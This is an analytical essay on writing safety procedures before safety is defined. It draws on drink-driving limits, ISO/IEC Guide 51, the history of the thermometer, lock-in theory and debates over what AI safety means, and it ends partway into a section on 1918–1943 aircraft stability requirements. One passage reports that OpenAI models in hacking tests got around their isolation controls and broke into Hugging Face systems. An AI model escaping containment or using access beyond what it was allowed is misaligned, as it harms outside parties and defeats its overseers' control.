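# Safety Procedures Without an Agreed Definition of Safety: Lessons from Aviation, Medicine and Computer Security for Frontier AI

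## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A safety procedure is a written set of steps, tests or limits that people follow to keep an activity from doing harm. Pilots follow one before take-off, and surgical teams follow one before an operation. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have written their own, and lawmakers have begun to turn parts of them into legal duties. Researchers still disagree, however, about what it would mean for such a system to be safe.

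Aircraft designers, doctors and computer security specialists all wrote safety procedures before they had settled what they meant by "safe". An early procedure may help a field work out what it means by safety, but it may also hide a disagreement or fix one narrow idea of safety in place for decades. The same procedure can do some of each. Philosophers, sociologists, lawyers and economists have studied these effects, mostly without reference to safety, and their terms make the cases easier to compare.

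### From a judgment to a test

*Proceduralization* means replacing an open judgment about whether something is safe with steps, tests, thresholds or documents that someone can check. The breath test for drivers is an example. Without it, a police officer has to judge whether a driver is fit to drive from signs such as slurred speech or drifting across the lane. Officers may rely on different signs, and a lawyer can dispute them in court. The breath test estimates the alcohol in the driver's blood, and a driver above the legal limit has committed an offence even if they were driving well.

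A drink-driving limit uses alcohol in the breath as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, for the danger to people on the road that the law is meant to reduce. Proxies miss things, as when a sober driver who has not slept for thirty hours passes the test. The limit also marks an *acceptable risk*, the level of risk that someone with authority has decided to tolerate. When Utah lowered its limit from 0.08 to 0.05 percent at the end of 2018, driving at 0.06 percent became illegal, though it was no more dangerous than the day before. If people come to treat "unfit to drive" as simply meaning "over the limit", they have adopted an *operational definition*, which defines a term by the test for it.

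That last idea goes back to the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman, who had a practical reason for it. His apparatus reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had produced before, where every existing gauge broke down and it was unclear what a figure for the pressure meant. In 1927 Bridgman wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a line that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). His main example was length. People measure a football pitch with a tape, the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light, and the distance to a far star by a long chain of inference. Bridgman held that these are, strictly, different concepts, and that scientists may use one name for them only because the methods give the same numbers wherever two of them overlap.

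Most philosophers now regard the strong form of this view as extreme, and the breath test shows one reason. If "fit to drive" means only passing the test, nobody can say that the test passed an unfit driver. The more modest advice to find out which operation people use to apply a word, and over what range anyone has checked that operation, is still sound.

### A definition that leaves the question open

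Engineers do have an agreed definition of safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish Guide 51 for the committees that write technical standards. Its third edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society", and the guide treats "acceptable" as a synonym for "tolerable". The first edition already defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm".

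An engineer can't tell from this whether a particular ladder is safe. ISO/IEC defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. In this sense, a device that leaks its owner's private letters does no harm, unless we read "property" very broadly. Whether a risk is tolerable can also depend on who bears it. In slides on the tolerability of risk, Billarand (2022) gives a range of yearly probabilities of death that is tolerable for workers but, outside exceptional circumstances, unacceptable for the public. Under the definition of safety, a plant could therefore be safe for its workers but unsafe for people living across the road, even if both groups faced the same hazard.

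ISO/IEC give no figure for how much risk is tolerable. They list considerations, including society's values, what is achievable and what is cost-effective, and tell drafters to review the level as technology and knowledge improve. An entry on electrical energy storage in the IEC vocabulary states that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". The same entry classifies every storage system as being in either a safe or an unsafe state, based on a threshold that someone still has to set.

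Who draws the line for tolerable risk is the least settled question. Guide 51 leaves the risk assessment either to the committee that drafts a standard or to the manufacturer who uses it, so in practice those people decide for the rest of society. The guide needed approval from three quarters of the national bodies that voted on it. A definition that set a number, or said who chooses it, would probably have been much harder to approve.

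ISO/IEC seem aware of the difficulty, because they advise drafters to avoid the word "safe" where they can, and to write "slip resistant floor-covering", for example, instead of "safe floor-covering". This is good advice, and it is also proceduralization on a very small scale. An inspector can test a floor for slip resistance, but a floor that passes may still give off poisonous fumes when it burns.

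### The case for acting first

People can agree on what to do without sharing a definition. Judges often do this. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how members of a court settle on a result and a narrow reason for it while disagreeing about the deeper principle. When an abstraction divides them, they turn to particulars. An *incompletely theorized agreement* is an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. For example, a legislature might pass a breath-alcohol limit with the votes of one member who wants fewer road deaths, another who thinks drunken driving is wrong even when nobody gets hurt, and a third who wants a rule that the police can enforce. They would not pass the limit if they first had to agree on a theory of road safety.

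Sunstein values such agreements for more than convenience, because they give a divided society stability and let people show respect for one another by not forcing a decision on the deepest question. In a later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he distinguished agreement on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", from agreement on particular doctrines and practices. Guide 51's definition of safety is an agreement of the first kind and the breath-alcohol limit is one of the second, and a field can have either without the other.

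The most detailed example of the same thing in science comes from a natural history museum. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how environments shape the distribution of species. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife. Amateur collectors liked camping and collecting, trappers wanted money, and the university wanted prestige. Grinnell did not try to convert any of them to ecological theory. The museum taught collectors a strict method for preserving and labelling animals, and had them record the habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook format. Collectors could follow this method without knowing any evolutionary theory and still produce specimens and records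 that biologists could use.

From this Star and Griesemer concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation nor for the successful conduct of work." They called a shared thing, term or document that lets groups cooperate while each understands it differently a *boundary object*. Examples included a well-labeled stuffed bird and the idea of California. The word "safety" may be a boundary object, but vagueness alone doesn't make it one. A later article, *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l’origine d’un concept*, criticizes users of the idea for focusing on the object's flexible meaning and neglecting how work is arranged around it, including how people move back and forth between a loose shared version and precise local ones.

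Star and Griesemer remark that differences of belief about evolution at the museum tended to give way to a focus on "how" rather than "why". This was harmless and even helpful for collecting birds, but it could be a problem for a safety procedure, since the people following the steps may stop noticing that they disagree about what the steps are for. Star and Griesemer also admit that they cover the director and the sponsor more fully than the collectors, so the evidence for how well the arrangement worked comes mostly from the people who ran it.

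### How the thermometer corrected the idea of temperature

A stronger claim is that a crude procedure can improve the ideas behind it, as well as help people cooperate. The best case for this is the history of the thermometer, which the philosopher of science Hasok Chang told in a 2004 book. NYU's lecture notes, *Inventing Temperature*, follow that book chapter by chapter. Chang began by wondering how anyone knows that a thermometer is right, and he explained the difficulty in an interview, The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, one would plot its volume against the true temperature, but finding the true temperature requires a thermometer that one already trusts.

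The NYU notes describe the puzzle in general form. Someone wants to measure a quantity X but cannot observe it, so they infer it from an observable quantity Y using a law, X = f(Y). Testing that law would require values of both X and Y, but nobody has the values of X. Anyone who uses a proxy for safety faces the same puzzle. The people who made thermometers solved it in stages, over about two and a half centuries.

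People first judged temperature by touch. Early devices, which historians call thermoscopes, were glass tubes of liquid without any numbers, and people trusted them because the liquid rose when the air felt warmer. But if someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold for a while, then moves both to lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermoscope gives one reading. People trusted the thermoscope over sensation in such cases, even though they had first trusted it because it agreed with sensation. For such a step, Chang requires the new standard to agree with the old one well enough to deserve the same name, but allows it to contradict the old one in particular cases.

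Putting numbers on a thermometer required fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept private standards "without any agreement or reference to one another". Makers had tried candle flames, melting butter, the greatest heat of summer and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. Boiling water looked better, but its temperature turned out to vary. The NYU notes record that the Swiss natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc shook a flask of water for four weeks to get the air out, and found that the purified water did not boil until about 112°C. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac measured 101.232°C in a glass vessel and 100.000°C in a metal one. Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam above the water because it was steadier, and that worked. Around 1880 John Aitken showed that steam holds its temperature because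 ordinary air is full of dust, which the standard had depended on for a century without its users noticing.

Fixing two points on a thermometer's scale does not determine the readings between them. Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 because their makers had marked them that way, but they disagreed in between. When mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water read 26. De Luc argued for mercury after mixing hot and cold water in known amounts, but his argument assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which John Dalton denied. Because there were rival theories of heat, theory could not establish which liquid was correct.

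In 1847, Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without relying on the theories. If a type of thermometer measures something real, instruments of that type should at least agree with each other, so he compared them. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5°C and one made with another read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 of a degree of each other up to about 340°C. According to the NYU notes, Regnault still had mercury thermometers inside the apparatus, but only where their errors were too small to matter. The test could also have been inconclusive, for instance if instruments within each of two types had agreed with each other but the two types had disagreed.

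The concept of temperature changed last. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, and in 1854 he defined one using an ideal heat engine. The NYU notes give the definition as T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂, meaning that the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat the engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Nobody can build that engine, so Thomson and James Joule measured how far real gases depart from an ideal gas, and calculated that the air thermometer was wrong by about 0.4 of a degree at 300°C. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier put air-thermometer readings into the formula for the correction and recalibrated the thermometer with the result, a process they could then repeat. Although this uses the thermometer's own readings to correct it, the first error is small, and if each round makes it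 smaller, the readings converge on the new scale.

Chang calls this *epistemic iteration*, which means using a rough measure to learn enough to correct both the measure and the concept behind it. An article quoted by the blogger skybrian argues that the invention of the thermometer did little to change the concept of temperature, and that Fahrenheit's reliable instrument and Thomson's unit of measure did much more. That account gives the credit to later and better measurements, but it still fits the general pattern. Chang does not promise that iteration will succeed. Some starting points are dead ends, and the example given on The HPS Podcast is alchemy.

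The thermometer is an imperfect model for safety procedures, which are often harder to test. Two thermometers in the same bath show any disagreement immediately, in numbers, and without harming anyone. A procedure against a rare disaster can't be checked this way, because ten years without a disaster are almost as likely under a useless procedure as under a good one. Even thermometers misled people outside the range where anyone had checked them. In the 1730s the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin, travelling in Siberia, trusted a reading of −120°F from a thermometer whose mercury had frozen. According to the NYU notes, Claude Pouillet later put mercury's freezing point at about −41°F, so the thermometer had stopped working nearly eighty degrees above the reading Gmelin trusted.

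### Procedures that stay, and procedures that nobody follows

Iteration also needs people who are free to change the procedure. Economists use the term *lock-in* for a standard that stays in use because switching is costly, even after people know of a better one. The economic historian Paul David's 1985 paper *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* gives the famous example. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had QWERTY machines, which offices kept buying because typists knew the layout. By the time August Dvorak patented a supposedly faster layout in 1936, hardly anyone had a reason to switch unless others did too.

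W. Brian Arthur worked out the mechanism in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Suppose that technologies A and B compete, and that each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A person who naturally prefers A gets a + r·n(A) from choosing A and b + r·n(B) from choosing B. Here a is larger than b, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds. This person will switch to B once

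n(B) − n(A) > (a − b)/r.

With a = 10, b = 8 and r = 0.1, once B leads by more than 20 adopters, even people who prefer A choose B, so B's lead keeps growing. Who happened to arrive first has then decided the outcome, which need not be the better one.

The evidence for lock-in is weaker than the mathematics. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the tests favouring Dvorak's layout were poor and that QWERTY may not be inferior. A regulator can also order everyone to switch at once, which the adopters in Arthur's model cannot do. Still, safety procedures accumulate the kind of obstacles to switching that the model describes, in training, paperwork, contracts and years of records that would not be comparable with those from a new measure. Some lock-in hardly matters, such as Americans' continued use of Fahrenheit, which is easily converted to Celsius.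 But if a procedure has recorded the wrong quantity, no arithmetic can convert those records into records of the right one.

A stable procedure is not always a bad one, though Chang and the economists differ on this. Psychiatrists once asked Chang whether their diagnostic categories might be stuck in a stable state that was not the best available. Chang replied that reaching a stable place at all "is worth something". That seems right as long as the people who settled on a procedure would still change it if given good evidence.

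A procedure can also remain official while people do something else in practice. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal structures largely because outsiders expect them, and that having these structures brings legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work. Where the rules fit the work badly, managers keep the two separate and avoid looking closely. A school, for example, checks that its teachers hold certificates and that pupils attend, but seldom inspects lessons. *Decoupling* is formal compliance that does not reflect what an organization does in practice. Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory but did not measure how common decoupling is, so the theory is more useful for knowing what to look for than for predicting what will happen.

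In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, doubted that inspection is a sufficient remedy. As audits spread through British public life, from hospitals to universities, he noticed that auditors mostly examined an organization's systems of control rather than the work itself. Such audits can become rituals that provide comfort, and when one misses a scandal, the usual response is to call for more audits. Power also described the opposite of decoupling, in which people change their work to do whatever leaves good evidence for the auditors. On paper, an organization with either problem may look the same as one where the procedure works.

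### When agreement may never come

If a safety procedure has to wait until people agree on what safety means, it might never be written. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that people endlessly dispute the proper use of some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice. Such a concept expresses approval, has several parts that people can weigh differently, and stays open to revision as circumstances change. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use with real arguments.

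Safety fits much of this description. To call something safe is to approve of it, and the gaps in Guide 51 are places where reasonable people weigh things differently. But Gallie thought that the rivals in such a dispute all look back to a shared model, as democrats might look back to an earlier popular struggle, and it is not obvious what that model would be for safety. Parts of the dispute are also plainly factual, such as how often a bolt fails, and better evidence can settle them. So *essentially contested concept* probably describes the part of "safe" that concerns whose harm counts and how much of it is too much, and describes the rest badly.

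Where Gallie's argument does apply, waiting is a decision about safety. Until a legislature sets an alcohol limit, drunk drivers stay on the road and hit people while the search for a better theory continues. But Gallie's argument also counts against acting and then forgetting the dispute. If the dispute cannot end, any procedure favors one side. Gallie believed that open rivalry between the sides could improve all their arguments, and that benefit is lost if a procedure makes everyone forget they disagreed.

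### Four questions to ask of any case

1. Did the procedure improve the outcome it was meant to improve? The answer has to come from something other than the procedure's own records. For the breath test that means deaths and injuries on the road, and not the number of drivers who pass.

2. Did the disagreement stay visible? People can act together for different reasons and still write those reasons down. It is a bad sign if a newcomer could learn every step without finding out that anyone had ever objected to the aim.

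3. Did anyone correct the procedure when evidence went against it, and if so, who, and how fast? A user who meets the failures every day may have no power to change the rule, and the body with that power may never meet them.

4. What did the procedure leave out? Every proxy leaves something out, so the answer is never "nothing". What matters is whether the people who relied on the procedure knew about the gap, as a sensible officer knows about the sleepless driver, or were in Gmelin's position, reading a number off an instrument that had stopped measuring.

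## What people disagree about when they call AI safe

Researchers at a US National Science Foundation workshop had no single concise definition of safety, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Some considered a machine safe if it stays out of certain states, as a small drone does if it never hits the ceiling. Others meant that a machine withstands attackers, or that it does not harm the people who deal with it. A system can meet the technical definitions and still seem unsafe to the people around it.

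Definitions like these differ partly because they answer different questions. People disagree about which harms count and how severe they have to be, about whether a trained model can be safe apart from the setting in which someone uses it, and about who decides how much risk is acceptable. Whether the chatbot in the following imaginary case counts as safe depends on the answers. Its developer has tested it thoroughly and found that it cannot help anyone build a chemical or biological weapon. But some of its users already suffer from delusions, for instance that their neighbours are spying on them. They talk to the chatbot for hours every night, it agrees with them, and they get worse.

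### Which harms count

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the broadest answer in *What Is AI Safety?* They hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. That includes work on delusional users, biased hiring software, loss of privacy and human extinction. Many researchers would probably agree if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that in practice the field often treats catastrophe as its real subject and leaves bias to others.

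Their best argument is that ordinary and catastrophic harms often have the same causes. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the enormous quantity of text it learned from contained both. Methods for inspecting a model's internals, or for making it harder to manipulate, are useful against either. A field that shuts out people who study ordinary harms therefore loses knowledge it needs to address catastrophic ones.

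Someone who fears catastrophe may worry that it would get less attention in such a broad field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if work on it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it would not. This reply assumes that people can compare a thousand worsened delusions with a tiny chance of extinction, but there is no agreed scale for doing so. Their definition also marks out a field of research, so it makes the delusions a proper subject for safety researchers but doesn't tell the developer whether the chatbot is safe enough to release.

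The case for a narrow meaning was already familiar in March 2024, when Albergotti (2024) collected opinions on both sides in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* for the news site Semafor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for more than a decade, wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly, because different problems need different thinking. Anthony Aguirre, who directed the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extinction risks, advised people who worry about deepfakes to say "deepfakes". Albergotti compared the broad meaning to making the American workplace safety agency also prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. Another worry was that calling both bioweapons and chatbot speech "safety" issues could draw bioweapons, which hardly anyone favours, into Americans' bitter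 political fight over what chatbots should be allowed to say.

On the narrow view, which counts only catastrophes, our chatbot is safe, and its effect on delusional users is a matter for doctors or consumer protection. People can hold this view without thinking the delusions trivial. A company can change a chatbot after the first complaints, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction, so preventing extinction may well deserve its own specialists. The narrow view becomes a problem when the company advertises the chatbot as safe, because customers will understand the word in its everyday sense. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if safety means only avoiding catastrophe, developers can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

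Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, take a position in between. They would add psychological harm to the physical harm that engineers have traditionally worked to reduce, partly because of what people have learned about such harm from social media. They would leave out systemic harms, the harms AI does by reinforcing injustices across a whole society, because these present "intractable practical challenges for current safety methodologies". The chatbot's developer would then have to deal with the delusions. This seems workable, since an investigator can trace a path from the chatbot's replies to a particular person who got worse, then change the replies and see whether fewer people get worse. That is much harder for a slow loss of trust in elections. But whether today's methods can handle a harm is little guide to how much it matters, and limiting the definition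 to what those methods can handle comes close to Bridgman's strong view that a concept is nothing more than the ways of measuring it.

Some definitions instead sort harms by whether anyone intended them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as an AI system's property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes". Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, likewise treats unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event. This distinction reverses the narrow verdict on the chatbot. Its inability to help with weapons is a security feature, because it protects the public from malicious users, and the worsening delusions are the safety failure.

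### How severe a harm must be

The psychologist Nick Haslam observed in 2016 that the meanings of words for harm tend to widen over time, and named this *concept creep*. In the 1970s psychologists used "bullying" to mean children hurting weaker children repeatedly and on purpose. Later they also used it for milder acts, such as a single incident or an unintended one. Haslam calls this vertical creep. They also extended the word to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or sending threats online, which he calls horizontal creep.

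Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has widened in two ways since people began to apply it to AI. They start from a definition common in safety engineering, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, which is close to the one in Guide 51. They cite systemic injustice and human extinction as examples of horizontal creep, the spread to new kinds of harm. Vertical creep has added harms that engineers used to consider too mild to count, such as anxiety, low mood and dependence on a chatbot.

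The older definition, which Fearnley and Habli take as their starting point, also includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma. If one of the chatbot's users stops eating because they believe their food is poisoned, a safety engineer using that definition could reasonably call it harm. A user who grows a little more suspicious of the neighbours counts as harmed only under the wider definition. Many cases will lie between these two, and Fearnley and Habli note that the lack of a legal definition of psychological harm makes it hard to say where the line falls.

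Severity is also only half of risk, and the other half can matter more. Suppose that the chatbot has 100 million users and worsens the delusions of one in every 100,000. The risk to a typical user is tiny, but 1,000 people get worse. Suppose also that the developer's work on weapons removed a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that would kill a billion people. Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected loss of

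0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000 lives.

By this arithmetic, the work on weapons mattered more than the delusions do, because dying is worse than a deeper delusion, even though the attack would almost certainly never have happened. But while a doctor could examine the 1,000 users, nobody can check the one-in-a-million estimate. If the real chance was one in a billion, the expected loss falls to one life. Habli accepts the multiplication as the technical definition of risk but denies that risk is an objective fact that someone can simply calculate, and cases like this one are a good reason to agree. Much of the disagreement between people who fear catastrophe and people who study everyday harms is about how far to trust such small probabilities.

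### A safe model or a safe use

Developers test a model, the trained program itself, but people use it inside a product that may have its own instructions, a memory of past conversations, and access to other software. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is a mistake to look for safety in the model. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They think the mistake has led to several common practices, including heavy spending on *red teaming*, in which testers act as attackers before a model's release, and the search for an amount of computing power above which a model becomes dangerous enough to regulate.

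Their best argument is that a model can lack the facts it needs to tell whether a request is harmful. An email that asks staff to click a link and reset their passwords is routine if the IT department sends it and a crime if a thief does. The wording can be identical, and a thief who asks a chatbot to write the email will not mention the theft. Training cannot supply that missing fact, although the email provider might notice that a new account has just sent 10,000 copies.

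Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that the best way to prevent harm is sometimes to change the model and sometimes to change the product or the conditions of its use. This is sensible, but it answers a slightly different question from Narayanan and Kapoor's. They ask whether one can judge a model safe without knowing its setting, while Cullen asks where to put the protection. A person could agree with both, just as someone might fit a car with better brakes without believing they make every journey safe.

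In our example, the weapons result comes closest to being a fact about the model. If the model never learned the relevant chemistry, it lacks that knowledge in every product unless someone retrains it or connects it to a source that supplies it. Whether the model worsens delusions depends much more on who is talking to it, for how long, and whether it remembers earlier conversations. The same model might not do this inside a program that corrects spreadsheets. Combining a model with memory and tools can also create dangers that testing the model alone would miss. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, calls safety a "system property" because unsafe behaviour can arise from these connections even when the underlying model behaves well.

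### Who judges what is acceptable

Even if everyone agrees that the delusions count, are severe, and arise from the way people use the chatbot, somebody still has to decide whether 1,000 cases among 100 million users is too many. If no law sets a limit, the developer decides by releasing the chatbot.

Habli argues that this is a social decision, and that the people affected, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, should take part in it. They need to ask for whom a risk is unacceptable and what those people get in return. The chatbot may comfort a million lonely people while harming a thousand delusional people, and the lonely people cannot accept the risk on the others' behalf. The company earns money from both groups, which is a reason not to let it decide alone.

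The case for letting the developer decide how much harm is too much rests mostly on what the developer knows. Habli acknowledges that even businesses that build products on a general-purpose model often cannot see the model or its data well enough to estimate how likely harm is. The details of a weapons test are also poorly suited to public debate, and a person with a delusion may be the last to notice that the chatbot is making it worse. This knowledge gives the developer no special authority over how much harm is acceptable, which suggests that the developer should supply the evidence and somebody else should set the limit, as legislators set the legal alcohol limit for drivers using data from laboratories.

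### One word for several aims

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, treats AI safety as a boundary object, a shared idea that lets groups cooperate even though they understand it differently. Wang's main example compares two American documents. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) included discrimination and bias under safety, while SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, was mostly about mass casualties and huge financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Yet a presidential order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI covered civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons together.

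Wang thinks that this cooperation can hide political choices. American limits on selling advanced computer chips to China are mostly about competition, but they pass as a safety measure if people assume it would be dangerous for China to get ahead. People then seldom discuss whether the rivalry itself adds to the danger. Wang also recalls Kamala Harris's response, as vice president, to a 2023 summit largely about threats to humanity. Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

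Fearnley and Habli see both gains and losses in the wider meaning, and do not say which are greater. Developers who look for more kinds of harm may notice how one leads to another. Because "safe" could then mean many things, anyone writing a *safety case* may also have to name the harms it covers. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The losses include feuds between factions and the overloading of a single discipline. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague term also makes it easier to present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety, which is called *safetywashing*.

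People also disagree about the history behind "creep". Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House blueprint, told Albergotti that research on safe algorithms had always used a broad definition and that others were trying to narrow it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Extinction and injustice both look like later additions if we start from safety engineering, as Fearnley and Habli do, but only injustice does if we start from the people who first used the phrase. Each side can therefore accuse the other of changing what "safety" means, and the history won't settle what the word ought to mean now.

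### The institutes that dropped the word

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and both renamed theirs in 2025. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) explained that the name reflected a focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, in a statement published by the UK Parliament as *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the team had "always focussed on" these priorities and pointed to other programmes that dealt with bias. He also said that risks could come from the models themselves, which the word "security" might seem to leave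 out, as well as from people who misuse them.

The word "always" is hard to accept, because an early official description of the institute, which Fearnley and Habli quote, listed psychological impacts, biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things relevant to safety. The chatbot that worsens delusions fitted that list, but neither of the 2025 announcements mentions psychological effects.

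The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new centre would evaluate AI for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This only partly suited people who wanted safety to mean preventing catastrophe, because nobody can demonstrate extinction in advance, and a strict reading of "demonstrable" would therefore leave out much of what worries Yudkowsky.

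Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. But MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the view that the core mission was continuing. The tests that the center's staff run would be better evidence of how much has changed than its name.

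In December 2025 the international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members attributed the change to their long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Measurement and evaluation are procedures, and the new name doesn't state their purpose. That may have been part of its appeal, since governments with quite different ideas of safety can all agree to measure AI systems.

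### Definition first or procedure first

Habli claims that "swift and sustained progress is unlikely" until people agree on what safe use of AI means. Habli proposes defining it as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes one problem caused by the lack of an agreed definition of safety. AI developers often take safety to mean that the system does what they intended. Safety engineers distinguish the two, because a system can do what its designers intended and still hurt people. If AI developers borrow the engineers' methods without that distinction, the methods no longer work properly. Suppose our chatbot's designers wanted it to be warm and agreeable. A team that looks only for departures from that design would find nothing wrong if the chatbot agreed with a user that the neighbours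 were spies.

OpenAI favours the opposite order. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper of 21 October 2026, it urges governments to establish "consensus safeguards today", learn from experience, and strengthen the rules as AI becomes more capable. Its best argument is that time is short. OpenAI has described a closing window for putting safeguards in place before AI outpaces the institutions meant to govern it, and a debate about the meaning of safety could easily outlast that window. By consensus it means requirements like those shared by state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which it pointed to in a blueprint for a federal law. This resembles the agreements that Sunstein described among judges, since legislators can vote for the same requirement for different reasons. OpenAI has an interest in the result, because it will have to obey whatever rules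 governments adopt.

Habli and OpenAI disagree about what is holding the field back, and evidence could count against either claim. Their positions are less opposed than they sound, because Habli does not ask anyone to stop testing until the definition is finished, and OpenAI does not claim that definitions are useless.

Those who want the definition first would have to show that confusion about the word has caused failures that a shared meaning would have prevented. A good example would be two teams that both called a product safe but meant different things, leaving a harm that neither had checked for. They would also have to show that the definition changes decisions. Two people could both accept Habli's wording and still disagree about the chatbot, because one finds 1,000 cases unacceptable and the other does not. Habli could fairly answer that the wording at least makes them ask who bears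 the risk and what they get in return. But engineers have had almost the same definition for decades, so its supporters should be able to point to cases where asking those questions improved a decision.

People who want procedures first would have to show that experience can extend rules to new kinds of harm as well as make them stricter. OpenAI gives an example of learning from an incident. During tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI investigated and called for stronger standards across the industry. But almost any definition of safety covers a break-in at another company, so people immediately recognized this one as a safety failure. Worsening delusions could go on for years without entering anyone's safety records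 if the people keeping the records were told to look for weapons and cyber-attacks. Stricter weapons tests would not reveal them either. People who want procedures first would have a much stronger case if they could point to a harm that the first rules left out, that someone outside the companies reported, and that lawmakers then added in time to help the people suffering from it.

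## Aircraft handling: from pilots' opinions to written requirements, 1918–1943

In 1918, American engineers could not say how stable an aircraft ought to be, or how to check. By 1943 they had a list of requirements, many of them numerical, that designers could aim for and test pilots could verify. They drafted an early version before they had the evidence for it and corrected it later, so the episode is a fair test of the idea that a field can start with a procedure and learn from it. Most of the work took place at the Langley Field laboratory of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aeronautics research agency. Walter Vincenti's *What engineers know and how they know it* (1990) devotes a chapter to the episode as a case of how engineers establish what a design has to achieve.

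### How much stability pilots wanted

An aircraft is *inherently stable* if it returns to steady flight after a gust without the pilot's help. When Vincenti was a student in the late 1930s, his professors took it for granted that a good aircraft had this property. In *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* (Invention & Technology), he pointed out that a bicycle lacks it, and that children discard their training wheels once they can ride because the wheels interfere with steering. Aircraft involve the same trade-off, since one that strongly resists gusts is also harder for the pilot to manoeuvre.

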